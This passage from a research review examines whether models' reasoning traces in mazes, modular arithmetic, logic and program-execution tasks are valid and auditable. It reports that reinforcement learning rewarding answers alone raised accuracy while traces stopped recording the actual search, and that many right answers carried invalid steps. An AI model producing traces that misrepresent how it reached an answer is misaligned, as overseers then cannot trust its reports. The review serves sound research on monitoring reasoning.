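Other training runs gave very different comparisons. The table lists each model's accuracy on new problems of the kind it trained on, except that the Sokoban test puzzles had longer solutions than the training average.

| Training data | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 Wilson mazes (2025) | 50.1% | 51.6% |
| The same mazes, swapped in another random order (2025) | 50.1% | 41.5% |
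| 500,000 Wilson mazes (2025) | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| 50,000 Searchformer-style mazes (2025) | 47.0% | 23.4% |
| 500,000 Searchformer-style mazes (2026) | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| The same mazes, other starting parameters (2026) | 64.9% | 86.8% |
| 50,000 Sokoban puzzles (2025) | 1.1% | 2.3% |

The gap between 70.3% and 31.9% in the 2025 version may not show that correct traces hold a model back, because training on the larger set of mazes seems to have been incomplete or to have gone badly. The model trained on correct traces had scored higher, at 50.1%, with a tenth of the mazes and fewer than half as many training steps. In the 2026 version, the correct-trace model reached 79.9% with the same number of Wilson mazes and 250,000 steps instead of 200,000. The size of the gap therefore depends on how long the models train. Other settings may also have contributed, since a quarter more steps is a small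 change for so large an improvement.

On Searchformer-style mazes, with 50,000 examples, the model trained on correct traces scored twice as high as the one trained on swapped traces, but with 500,000 it scored much lower. At the larger size, the advantage of swapped traces remained after a change of starting parameters and after another random assignment of traces to mazes, which gave a score of 86.4%. At the smaller size, reassigning the traces to the Wilson mazes changed the swapped model's score by ten points, enough to turn a tie into a clear loss.

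Valmeekam and colleagues cite the Sokoban result as evidence that correct traces don't help more than swapped ones, but the evidence is weak because neither model had learned the task. A model trained on solutions without traces solved 18.1% of the same puzzles, so at this amount of training both kinds of trace reduced the number solved.

The advantage of swapped traces also disappeared in a preliminary test on a pretrained model. After fine-tuning on 50,000 Wilson mazes, Qwen3-8B solved nearly all new Wilson mazes, whether its training traces were correct, swapped from other mazes or absent. The content of the traces helped on DFS mazes, where the model solved 99.3% with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with none.

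The paper reports 58.9% validity among right answers for the second run on Searchformer-style mazes, compared with 81.1% for the first, but the 58.9% may be a share of all outputs. On all five types of maze, the second run's validity is slightly below its accuracy, as it would be if it were measured over all outputs. If so, validity among right answers was about 91%, and the second run was more reliable than the first.

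The maze experiments show that training on irrelevant traces can produce an accurate model, but not that irrelevant traces are generally as good as correct ones.

### Mixed traces and rewards for answers alone

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. Accuracy was highest when all traces were correct or all were swapped, and lower in between. One possible reason is that a model trained only on correct traces can take the plan from its trace, and one trained only on swapped traces can ignore its trace. A model trained on a mixture has to learn both methods and when to use each.

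They then trained models further by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct plans but not correct traces. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts each problem several times (16 here) and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely.

For the model trained on correct traces of Searchformer-style mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, the score that the swapped model had reached without this extra training. Validity among the right answers fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying the figures gives the shares of all outputs:

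| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid trace | 45.6% | 38.7% |
| Right answer, invalid trace | 10.6% | 50.4% |
| Wrong answer | 43.8% | 10.9% |

The model's accuracy rose by 33 points, but none of the gain came with valid traces. Across all five maze types, parsing errors fell from 31% to 22% of outputs, while attempts to close a cell that was not on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. The model had learned to write better-formed text but had stopped keeping proper records of the search. Skipping a `create` line is one way to cause the closing error, and a reward for the plan alone does not discourage it.

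The same training didn't always damage traces. For the model trained on Wilson mazes, the share of all outputs with a valid trace rose from 42.6% to 47.8%. The effect also varied among the models trained on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. The next table gives their results on Wilson mazes before and after reinforcement learning.

| Swapped share of training traces | Accuracy | Validity among right answers |
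|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| 50% | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
| 75% | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

Accuracy rose in all three training runs. Validity rose where most of the training traces were correct and fell where at least half were swapped, a drop that a developer tracking only accuracy would miss. When only the answer is rewarded, the effect on the traces depends on the model's existing tendencies and on which of them happen to accompany correct answers.

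### Checking arithmetic against known dependencies

School arithmetic gives a different kind of trace, a series of calculations with no search to record. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) built iGSM, a generator of word problems that resemble those in GSM8K. They concluded that language models trained on these problems learn to solve them through "true generalization" and not by memorising templates. In September 2026, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues used iGSM again in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* to examine whether the models' written steps support such conclusions.

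The generator knows every quantity in a problem and which other quantities it depends on. The following problem has the same structure as an example of theirs, with more familiar objects:

- Each desk has 18 pens.
- Each room has 3 more desks than each desk has pens.
- Each desk has as many rulers as each room has desks.
- Each hall has 2 lamps.
- How many items of stationery does each room have?

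All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning only the remainder after division by 23 is kept, so 21 + 18 = 39 becomes 16. The correct trace computes five quantities.

| Quantity | Line in the trace | Quantities it must use |
|---|---|---|
| Pens per desk | p = 18 | none |
| Desks per room | d = 3 + p = 21 | p |
| Rulers per desk | r = d = 21 | d |
| Items per desk | t = r + p = 21 + 18 = 16 | r and p |
| Items per room | z = d × t = 21 × 16 = 14 | d and t |

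The lamps don't affect the answer. No sentence gives the number of items per desk, so the model has to infer that it is the sum of the pens and rulers. iGSM measures difficulty by the number of operations. It counts each constant, each copy and each calculation with two numbers as one operation, so this problem has five.

The checker reads the trace line by line and applies four tests. Every symbol must be defined before it is used, every quantity must use exactly the inputs the problem prescribes, the arithmetic must be right, and the last line must define the requested quantity. If the model writes z = 21 × 16 = 15, the trace fails the arithmetic test. If the model uses d instead of r and writes t = d + p, the value is still 16 because d and r are both 21, but the trace fails the input test.

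The second rejection is strict, because the problem states that r equals d and a teacher might accept d + p as a shortcut. But the checker is too lenient about operations, because it ignores which one combines the inputs. If the model writes t = r − p = 3, the inputs and the arithmetic both pass. The next line becomes z = 21 × 3 = 17, and the checker accepts a trace that ends in a wrong answer.

### Right answers with invalid traces

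Puduppully and colleagues trained networks with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. The generator supplied about 51 million new problems throughout training, each with a correct trace that contained no unnecessary steps. They then tested the networks on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level.

| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with a valid trace (share of all outputs) | Right answers whose trace is invalid |
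|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 68.1% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 53.2% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

Within the trained range, the answer and its trace were almost always both right or both wrong. But at 23 operations, nearly a third of the right answers had an invalid trace.

This decline happened because individual steps became less reliable once the problems were longer than any in training, not just because there were more steps. If the chance of a mistake per operation had stayed the same as at 15 operations, about 97% of outputs at 23 operations would have had a right answer and a valid trace, but only 39.7% did. This doesn't contradict the horizon-free bounds from learning theory, which cover only problems like those in the training data.

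On problems with 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. In 366 of these traces, the fault could be found without seeing the problem, usually because the trace didn't parse. One, for example, used a capital U after defining only a lowercase u. The other 384 passed every check that doesn't require the problem, and nearly all of them used the wrong quantity in a step. None of the 750 contained an arithmetic error, so an overseer who only rechecked the arithmetic would have caught none of them.

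A wrong step can leave the answer intact in several ways. Puduppully and colleagues sorted the 377 cases in which a step used the wrong inputs:

| How the answer survived | Cases |
|---|---|
| The wrong input or the result had the right value | 234 |
| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
| The wrong value reached the answer, which came out right anyway | 20 |
| No later step used the wrong value | 4 |

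Some features of iGSM make it easy for a wrong step to still lead to a right answer. Every value is one of only 23 numbers, and multiplying by zero gives zero even if the other factor is wrong. About 15% of problems have the answer 0. In ordinary arithmetic, more of these wrong steps would have produced wrong answers, and the share of right answers with invalid traces would probably have been lower.

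The strict test of inputs also inflates the figure if some of the 234 substitutions were legitimate shortcuts, such as d for r. Even if all 234 were legitimate, 516 of the 2,376 right answers (22%) would still have had an invalid trace.

The decline in accuracy also varies between training runs. A second model trained with the same recipe solved 47.3% of 23-operation problems correctly, compared with 58.0% for the first. In both runs, 68% of the correct answers had a valid trace. Doubling the number of training steps raised that share only to 71%.

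Ye and colleagues reported much better results. Their model scored 76.8% at 23 operations, against 39.7% in the replication, even though they counted an answer as right only if its trace also passed their checker. This means at most 23.2% of its outputs could have combined a right answer with an invalid trace, so fewer than a quarter of its right answers had invalid traces. Puduppully and colleagues followed the same recipe and don't explain why their model scored lower. Their 31.6% therefore applies to their model and not to the task in general.

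### Swapped, shuffled and padded traces

As in the maze study, the researchers trained further models on altered traces. The table gives answer accuracy by number of operations.

| Training traces | Up to 15 | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
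| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| All quantities computed, needed or not | 98.9% | 86.5% | 75.3% | 68.7% |

None of the shuffled or swapped models ever wrote a valid trace.

The 81.7% for swapped traces comes mostly from easy problems. The model was nearly perfect on problems with up to four operations, but at ten it answered only 37% correctly. From 15 operations upwards, it did little better than the roughly 15% a model would score by always answering 0. A model that wrote no trace did slightly better than the swapped one at every level. In two of the published examples, the swapped model wrote almost the same three lines about canned peas and canned broth, then correctly answered a question about sharks in one and newts in the other.

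To make shuffled traces, the researchers shuffled the tokens in the first sentences of a correct trace together as one block and left the rest readable. Because the block always stops at a sentence boundary, the 10% version scrambles 21% of the tokens and the 30% version 29%. The model trained on the 10% version matched the one trained on correct traces. The 30% model was clearly worse but still scored 75% at 15 operations, three times the score of the model trained without traces.

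Some of the content therefore survives in the scrambled block. In one published output, two of the readable steps take the values 13 and 22 from the block, and both values are correct. A validator rejects this trace just as it rejects a trace about canned peas, even though this one contains intermediate results for the problem. Zero validity means that an overseer can't follow the steps, but the text may still have been useful to the model.

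The last row of the table concerns unnecessary steps. Ye and colleagues found that their models compute only the quantities a question needs and took this as a sign of planning, but their training traces contained only those quantities. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that compute every quantity in the problem, the model computed unneeded quantities too. On problems with 15 operations, it computed an average of 2.45 unneeded quantities per trace, out of an average of 2.66 available.

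This model also scored higher at 23 operations than the one trained on minimal traces. A second run gave 67.0%, so the result is probably not due to chance, although the researchers treat differences of about ten points between models as noise. Padded traces are longer, so the model may have scored higher because it had more practice at writing many steps.

In a final test, the researchers changed only the question in a problem. Every training question asks about the last quantity in the chain, which no other quantity depends on. In the stationery problem, that is items per room. On such questions, a model that always works towards the end of the chain would appear to be selecting the relevant steps. If the question asks for rulers per desk instead, there is no need to calculate items per desk or items per room.

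In problems generated with 20 operations, changing the question raised the share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the extra quantities were steps towards the original question's answer, although such quantities made up at most 28% of those available. The model evidently tends to keep working towards the original question. But Puduppully and colleagues overstate this result in concluding that minimality fails, because more than 90% of the correct answers still had no unnecessary steps.

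### Why swapped traces worked in mazes and failed in arithmetic

On problems with 20 to 23 operations, the model trained on correct traces scored between 58% and 83%, while the model trained on swapped traces scored about 17%. In mazes, training on swapped traces often worked as well as training on correct ones, and sometimes much better.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tests are hard in different ways. An unfamiliar type of maze rearranges the walls within a grid of the same size. A harder iGSM problem needs a longer chain of dependent calculations, which eventually becomes too long for the network to work through internally. The scores support this, because the swapped model had already failed at 15 operations, within the training range, so the length of the chain matters more than whether the problem is unfamiliar.

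Saparov and colleagues found that a transformer's reach through a graph can double with each layer, so much of the work in a maze can happen in parallel. A swapped trace also gives a maze model thousands of extra tokens, and the network can use the computation behind each one to work on the real maze, regardless of the token's content. Puduppully and colleagues cite earlier work in which meaningless filler tokens helped with a task that splits into parallel parts but didn't seem to replace step-by-step reasoning. In iGSM, extra tokens made little difference, as accuracy hardly changed when the swapped traces had as many operations as the correct ones.

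The form of the answer may also matter. A maze plan lists every cell on the route, so a model that ignores its trace can still work out the route step by step while writing the plan. In iGSM the answer is a single number, which the model has to produce immediately after the trace.

The comparison between swapped and correct traces in mazes also depends on how badly the correct-trace models did. About a third of their outputs had parsing errors, and one model went from 31.9% to 79.9% when the researchers retrained it for more steps. The iGSM model was trained on about a hundred times as many different problems as the maze models. With comparable training, correct traces might have done better than swapped ones in mazes too, as they did for Qwen3-8B on DFS mazes.

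Most of the evidence fits the idea that a trace's content matters when the answer depends on a long chain of results that the network can't compute internally. One could test this directly in mazes by training a model with each A* trace replaced by a single meaningless token, repeated to the same length. If this model did as well as the one trained on swapped traces, the advantage would come from the extra computation alone.

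### What a validator would accept and reject

For an auditor, the iGSM study gives all four combinations of answer and trace. At 23 operations, the counts out of 4,096 outputs are:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 1,626 | 109 |
| Invalid trace | 750 | 1,611 |

An auditor who accepted only outputs with valid traces would keep 1,735 of them, and 94% of those would have the right answer, compared with 58% of all outputs. The auditor would also reject 750 right answers because their traces were invalid. So even where validity has fallen furthest, a valid trace is a good reason to trust an answer, though an invalid one is a much weaker reason to dismiss it.

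The 109 wrong answers with valid traces passed the check at least partly because the checker does not test operations. At 20 operations, 124 of 132 such traces contained the same kind of mistake. Their final step read the right quantities but multiplied them in the wrong pairs, such as the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. A checker that also compared the operations with the problem would catch these mistakes. Even on familiar problems, with 15 operations, 20 of the 49 wrong answers had traces that passed.

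A maze validator is less useful. It rejects 2.3% of right answers on familiar Wilson mazes, up to 48% on longer problems, and 57% after reinforcement learning on Searchformer-style mazes. If it compares the written plan with the trace, it can't pass a plan that crosses a wall or misses the goal. Without that comparison, it would have passed the 8% of the Wilson model's outputs that gave a legal trace and then a different plan. But an auditor can check the plan directly and read far less text. In a maze with only one route, a plan that reaches the goal without doubling back is also the shortest, so the trace adds nothing. In open mazes, a trace could prove that no shorter route exists, but the published validator doesn't test for that.

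In both studies, the check works only because the checker has a formal description of the problem. A correct A* trace from another maze looks flawless unless it is compared with the current maze's walls and starting cell. In iGSM problems with 23 operations, half of the invalid traces that reach right answers look sound until the checker compares each step with the list of dependencies. If an auditor has only the problem's prose, someone has to extract those dependencies first, and a mistake could make the checker reject good traces or accept bad ones. An auditor who has the dependencies and the operations could compute the answer without the model, so in iGSM the check is mainly useful for studying how the model behaves.

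## Fine-tuned language models: rule-made, distilled and human-written traces compared

Most of the networks in the maze and arithmetic experiments started from random parameters and learned only from their training problems. A pretrained language model can already answer many questions and has its own way of writing out steps. The source of its training traces may therefore matter for reasons other than their correctness, such as how closely they resemble text the model already writes.

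The most direct comparison of trace sources is *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025; published at ACL 2026), from the group behind the maze study. The group fine-tuned small models to answer questions about a passage, using traces filled in by a rule, traces distilled from DeepSeek R1, and two kinds of rewritten R1 trace.

### Correct and incorrect traces from the same template

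In CoTemp, their main dataset, a passage lists dated facts about a person, and the question asks what else was true at the same time. One question asks who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked for Haigazian University. He was at Haigazian from 1965 to 1966 and at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, so the answer is the museum. The rule-made trace has two steps:

1. Name the relation between the two periods, which here is "during".
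2. Quote the fact that answers the question, which here is the museum job.

A program can check both steps against the dataset's labels. The researchers made incorrect traces by putting a wrong relation and a wrong fact into the same template and keeping the right answer. They repeated the experiment on MARCO, which pairs real search queries with long web passages, and on bAbI, a set of short artificial stories that test simple deductions. The table gives answer accuracy.

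| Dataset | Model | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

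No kind of training scores best in all seven rows. Training on correct traces beats training on incorrect ones in four rows, but it clearly beats training without traces in only one. In that row, Qwen3-1.7B scored 3.4% without traces while a smaller model scored 33.4%, so the baseline may simply have failed.

The CoTemp figures look like averages over four types of question, the smallest with only 87 test questions, so gaps of three or four points may be chance. With Qwen3-1.7B, incorrect traces lead correct ones by 11 points, which is less likely to be chance. That lead shrinks to six points on a score that gives partial credit, and with the 8-billion-parameter model correct traces score higher.

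Two results from the checks on the traces are puzzling. After training on correct traces, Qwen3-1.7B named the right relation on 47% of CoTemp questions and quoted the right fact on 79%, but only 53% of its answers were right, even though the fact contains the answer. After training on traces that always quoted a wrong fact, the model still quoted the right one 57% of the time. Lenient scoring of the quoted facts would explain both results.

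Bhambri and colleagues conclude that a correct trace does not reliably lead to a correct answer. Their evidence includes a statistical test that found no significant link between the two, but they ran it only on models trained on incorrect traces, where there was no reason for the answer to depend on the trace. They also report that Llama-3.2-1B followed a correct trace with a wrong answer on 94.8% of MARCO samples. That can't be a share of all outputs, because the model answered a third of the questions correctly. The accuracies in the table are more reliable evidence.

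These traces are much simpler than a solver's run, averaging about 45 words with no search or calculation. The template quotes the museum job without comparing any dates, so the model has to find the overlapping period internally, much as it would without a trace. A poor result for this template is therefore weak evidence against traces that print the whole computation.

### The best training traces were the hardest to read

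For the distilled traces, Bhambri and colleagues collected R1's output on the CoTemp training questions and kept the cases where the answer was correct. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, then wrote a summary of each trace in under 100 words and a separate after-the-fact explanation of the answer. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of text.

R1's own traces gave the highest accuracy on all four models except Qwen3-8B. The group's August 2025 paper on the same experiment, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, reports that rule-made traces came last, whether correct or incorrect. The comparison doesn't control for length. R1's traces are far longer than the template-based ones, so their lead may come from the extra computation rather than their content.

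The researchers then asked 100 people to rate the traces from 1 to 5. Each person saw one kind of trace for the same five questions, together with the predicted answers. The table gives the average rating for each group of 25.

| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-made correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
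| Understood why the model reached its answer | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Found the trace consistent with the passage | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Readers found R1's traces the hardest to follow and the most tiring, and the difference from rule-made traces was statistically significant on every dimension. Summaries and explanations took slightly less effort than rule-made traces but were less clear to readers.

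These ratings measure legibility, which is only part of auditing, and they can't establish faithfulness. The readers didn't have to find a mistake, and none of them saw the rule-made incorrect traces. A two-line template is just as easy to follow when it quotes the wrong fact.

Bhambri and colleagues recommend separating the traces that train a model from the explanations that users see. That would suit users, but an overseer who read only the explanation could miss an error in the trace, because the explanation may leave it out.

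### What people leave out

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared human-written solutions with distilled traces in mathematics and programming. They sampled traces from Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then trained a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, on each kind of text. Before this training, the smaller model scored 17% on MATH with four worked examples in the prompt. It scored 17% after training on human solutions, 19% after training on traces with wrong answers and 23% after training on traces with right ones.

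On GSM8K, fine-tuning on 594 examples gave a score of 29% with human solutions, 38% with right-answer traces and 40% with wrong-answer traces. A trace with a wrong answer can still have mostly correct steps. The researchers read ten of Gemma's wrong-answer traces and ten of its right-answer traces. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, while four of the right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed.

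Correct steps do matter when the style stays the same. The researchers had Gemma-2-27B write thoroughly flawed traces with invented formulas, then mixed these with its traces that reached the right answer. Accuracy on MATH fell from 23% with no flawed traces to 18% when they made up a quarter of the data, and to 8% when they made up all of it. By contrast, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that training only on flawed traces works nearly as well as the usual method. The kind of flaw probably matters, because a trace with one slip can still demonstrate a sound method, unlike one built on invented formulas.

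Chandra and colleagues attribute the weakness of human solutions mainly to how much they differ from the text a model would write itself. At the start of training, the average loss was 0.86 on human solutions and 0.57 on Gemma's. Training on paraphrases of the human solutions by Gemma-2-27B, which was instructed not to add detail, raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20%. The 9-billion-parameter version's score rose from 30% to 37%, higher than with any other source. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model's own traces also made better training data than those of the stronger R1. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the model than the originals, so this difference may not be the whole explanation.

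Style also affects whether a model starts to reason at length. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that 20 long traces from a reasoning model were enough to make Qwen2.5-32B do so. Human-written solutions did not have this effect, even after several rounds of revision.

People's solutions are also harder to check. Someone solving 3x + 5 = 20 may write "x = 5" as the next line. A checker that allows one operation per line rejects this, because the person subtracted 5 and divided by 3 at once. Accepting any line with the right value avoids this problem but doesn't check the method. Asking people to think aloud doesn't help either, because spoken reasoning leaves out well-practised steps, as *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) notes.

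Some human knowledge is tacit. A person experienced with a puzzle may see which cell to fill next without being able to state a rule for choosing it. For a model that imitates the person's solution, this knowledge is privileged information, like the scores that a solver program computes but doesn't print.

The time people need to write traces is another obstacle. If each example took ten minutes, writing the 7.4 million in FOL-Traces by hand would take 1.2 million hours, or about 600 years of full-time work for one person.

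A literature search found no experiment that trains the same model on human-written, distilled and solver-generated traces of the same problems. Chandra and colleagues included Countdown, for which a solver could generate traces, but they used only distilled ones, and the dataset has no human solutions. The school arithmetic problems in GSM8K would suit a three-way test because they already have human-written solutions, and a program could print the calculations once someone had formalized each problem.

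If human solutions are less effective for fine-tuning because they differ from a model's own style, raw solver traces should also be a poor choice, since their notation looks even less like ordinary prose. Evidence from program execution partly supports this.

### Learning from a bug finder

In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the output of Soteria, a symbolic execution engine, which runs a program on symbols that stand for all possible inputs. For the line `y = 10 / (x - 3)`, a test with x = 5 finds no error, but symbolic execution treats x = 3 as a separate case and reports a division by zero.

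The researchers ran Soteria on about a million C files and got 34,000 usable traces. They kept 3,208 in which a bug occurs on every possible input, and trained the model on them for about ten minutes. The test has 500 tasks, each with a C program and a property, such as "this program always terminates". Half of the properties hold. The table gives the share of each half that the model judged correctly, with and without written reasoning before the verdict.

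| Model | Written reasoning | Violations detected | True properties confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 49.4% | 90.7% |
| Original | Yes | 48.0% | 85.4% |
| Trained on bug traces | No | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Trained on bug traces | Yes | 67.3% | 78.0% |

Detection rose by 17.9 points from the first row to the last. Without written reasoning, training raised detection by 7 points but lowered correct confirmations by 11, so most of the change looks like a greater tendency to report bugs. With reasoning, training raised detection by 19 points and lowered correct confirmations by 7. Bayer and colleagues suggest that the model can apply what it learns in training only when it writes out its reasoning.

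The trained model also ran out of space before giving a verdict on 13.4% of tasks, which count as errors in the table. Among the tasks it finished, it detected 77.1% of violations and confirmed 90.8% of true properties. These figures may overstate its accuracy if the programs it failed to finish were the hardest.

The result depended heavily on the choice of traces. Detection without reasoning fell to 39.9% after training on all 34,495 traces and to 40.2% after training on the C files alone. The best traces kept the HTML markup that Soteria prints. With the markup removed, the reasoning model detected only 33.2% of violations and gave no verdict on 45% of tasks. Results were worse still when the traces were rewritten as prose summaries, with 25.2% overall accuracy and no verdict on 62% of tasks.

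Training improved detection at every program length, though detection still fell as programs got longer. It also improved detection of problems other than the memory errors and overflows that Soteria checks for. When both models reasoned first, detection rose from 82.5% to 94.5% for failures to terminate, from 45.0% to 69.0% for data races, and from 43.5% to 60.0% for reachability violations. Each of these percentages is based on only 50 programs. The study tested only C verification.

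The trained model writes its usual free-form reasoning instead of a Soteria trace, then gives a verdict, and the researchers scored only the verdict. Training on solver traces improved the answers here, but the important limitation for an overseer is that the model's output has no steps to replay.

### Execution traces, raw and rewritten

Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) report the clearest case of harm from raw traces in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*. They ran Python programs in a debugger that recorded each executed line and each variable change. They then fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-4B on three training sets: the raw records, the same records rewritten as natural-language reasoning by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and explanations that Qwen3-32B wrote without seeing the records. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests of coding, mathematics, science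 and general reasoning.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Raw execution traces | 36.4% |
| Explanations by the larger model | 56.9% |
| Execution traces rewritten as prose | 58.5% |

After training on raw traces, the model's accuracy fell from 59.5% to 3.1% on one set of mathematics problems, but only from 86.4% to 84.8% on another. The model could evidently still do mathematics, but it may have stopped presenting its work and answers in the form that some of the tests require. Training on the rewritten traces helped in new domains, but the average gain was less than two points.

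This seems to contradict Bayer and colleagues, who found that prose did worst, but the two groups used the traces differently. Jung and colleagues trained the model to respond to a question with the trace, while Bayer's group used the traces as additional reading material and relied on the model's existing way of reasoning.

*Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger collection, with 2.6 million narrated program executions. Further pretraining on it raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on nine mathematics tests from 57.4% to 64.8%. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose only from 77.6% to 78.8%, and its score on MATH fell from 50.9% to 44.8%. Mathematical problems make up 45% of the training examples, so these tests don't cover a new domain.

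Logic is a better test of transfer. On RuleTaker, where a model has to draw conclusions from stated facts and rules, Llama-3-8B improved from 2.8% to 42.4% after training on the narrated executions. But when the researchers also trained both versions on general instructions, the one with the narrated executions scored 66.2% and the one without them scored 60.4%. Much of the first gain probably came from learning how to respond to the question at all. The narrated executions may also have helped because a 72-billion-parameter model wrote them, and the comparisons don't include a model trained on an equal amount of ordinary distilled text.

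Traces can also serve as input. In *Do Code Semantics Help?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models to repair faulty programs, given the programs and their execution traces in five formats. They then tested the models on a different task, writing new programs. A model trained without traces scored best in seven of nine comparisons, and the researchers conclude that traces have limited value.

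That count includes models that never trained on the repair data. In each of the nine comparisons, at least one of the five trace formats scored higher than the model trained on the same repairs without traces. Most of these leads were under three points, and the best of five attempts will often beat a single one by chance. The repair training seems to have done more harm than the traces, since LLaMA's score on one test fell from 27.3% to 8.4% after training on the repairs without traces.

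There is little evidence of transfer from logic traces. Lee and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter network from scratch on FOL-Traces and tested whether it could label new formulas as true or false. It was right on 76% of the simplest formulas and 92% of the most complex, compared with about 50% for guessing. Greater complexity therefore did not reduce accuracy within the trained range, but the test required only a one-word answer, and the training experiments covered only logic. Existing reasoning models did poorly on the same material, and the best scored only about 27% when filling in two missing steps.

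### Rewriting and filtering

Raw solver traces are checkable, but training on them can make a general-purpose model worse at other tasks. Many researchers therefore have a language model rewrite the solver's output, or have it write the trace and use a solver to filter the results. Each method keeps a different part of the checkability of raw traces.

| Training text | What a program has checked | What can still be wrong |
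|---|---|---|
| Raw solver trace | Every step, if the solver is correct | The formal statement of the problem |
| Solver trace rewritten by a language model | Every step of the original, but not the prose | Any sentence |
| Model-written narration compared with execution logs | The listed values of variables | The explanation between them |
| Model-written steps run through a logic engine | The steps that translate and run | The premises, the translation and all other steps |
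| Model-written trace with a checked answer | The answer | Any step |

Rewritten traces can contain errors even though a program produced the original steps, because no program checks the rewritten sentences. Jung and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 look for errors in 200 rewritten traces, and it judged the steps correct in 91.5% of them, compared with 73.0% of explanations written without the execution record. The solver's output clearly helped, but about one rewritten trace in twelve still seemed to contain an error, and o3 can make mistakes as a judge.

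The instructions for rewriting can weaken the link further. In *Enhancing Video-LLM Reasoning via Agent-of-Thoughts Distillation* (2024), a program answers questions about videos and a language model turns the program's trace into prose. The prompt requires the model to reach the usual human answer even when the program's output differs, and to add reasonable content to fill gaps in the logic. The resulting text can read well but misrepresent what the program did.

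Chen and colleagues reversed the order by having Qwen2.5-72B narrate each execution and list the values of variables in a fixed format before a program compared those values with a real execution log. The program made this comparison for algorithm problems but checked only the final result for mathematics. After the check, the researchers converted the lists, which were the easiest part of the text for a program to read, back to ordinary prose because models trained on the fixed format sometimes produced malformed output on other tests.

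In Yang, Wan and Wang's *ORACLE* (2026), a language model writes one step at a time and translates it into logic, which an engine tries to run. If the step runs, the engine's conclusion goes into the trace. If it doesn't, the language model scores the step instead, so an unchecked step can end up in the trace. A step that runs can still have a false conclusion if a premise is false. For example, from "all birds can fly" and "a penguin is a bird", the engine validly derives that a penguin can fly.

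The engine also made little difference to accuracy. Across three models and six datasets, the full method scored about 0.6 points higher on average than a version without the engine, with differences ranging from 0.4 points lower to 1.9 points higher. The engine's checks could still matter to someone who wants to audit the steps.

Checking only a trace's final answer gives the least assurance that its steps are correct. For *Project Aletheia* (Dixit, Liang and Telang, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 500 reasoning traces for satisfiability problems, with mistakes and backtracking included. A solver confirmed the final assignment in 496 of them, but nothing checked the steps. Qwen2.5-7B backtracked on 2 of 40 test problems after training on these traces, and on none after training on versions without the mistakes. This difference could easily be due to chance.

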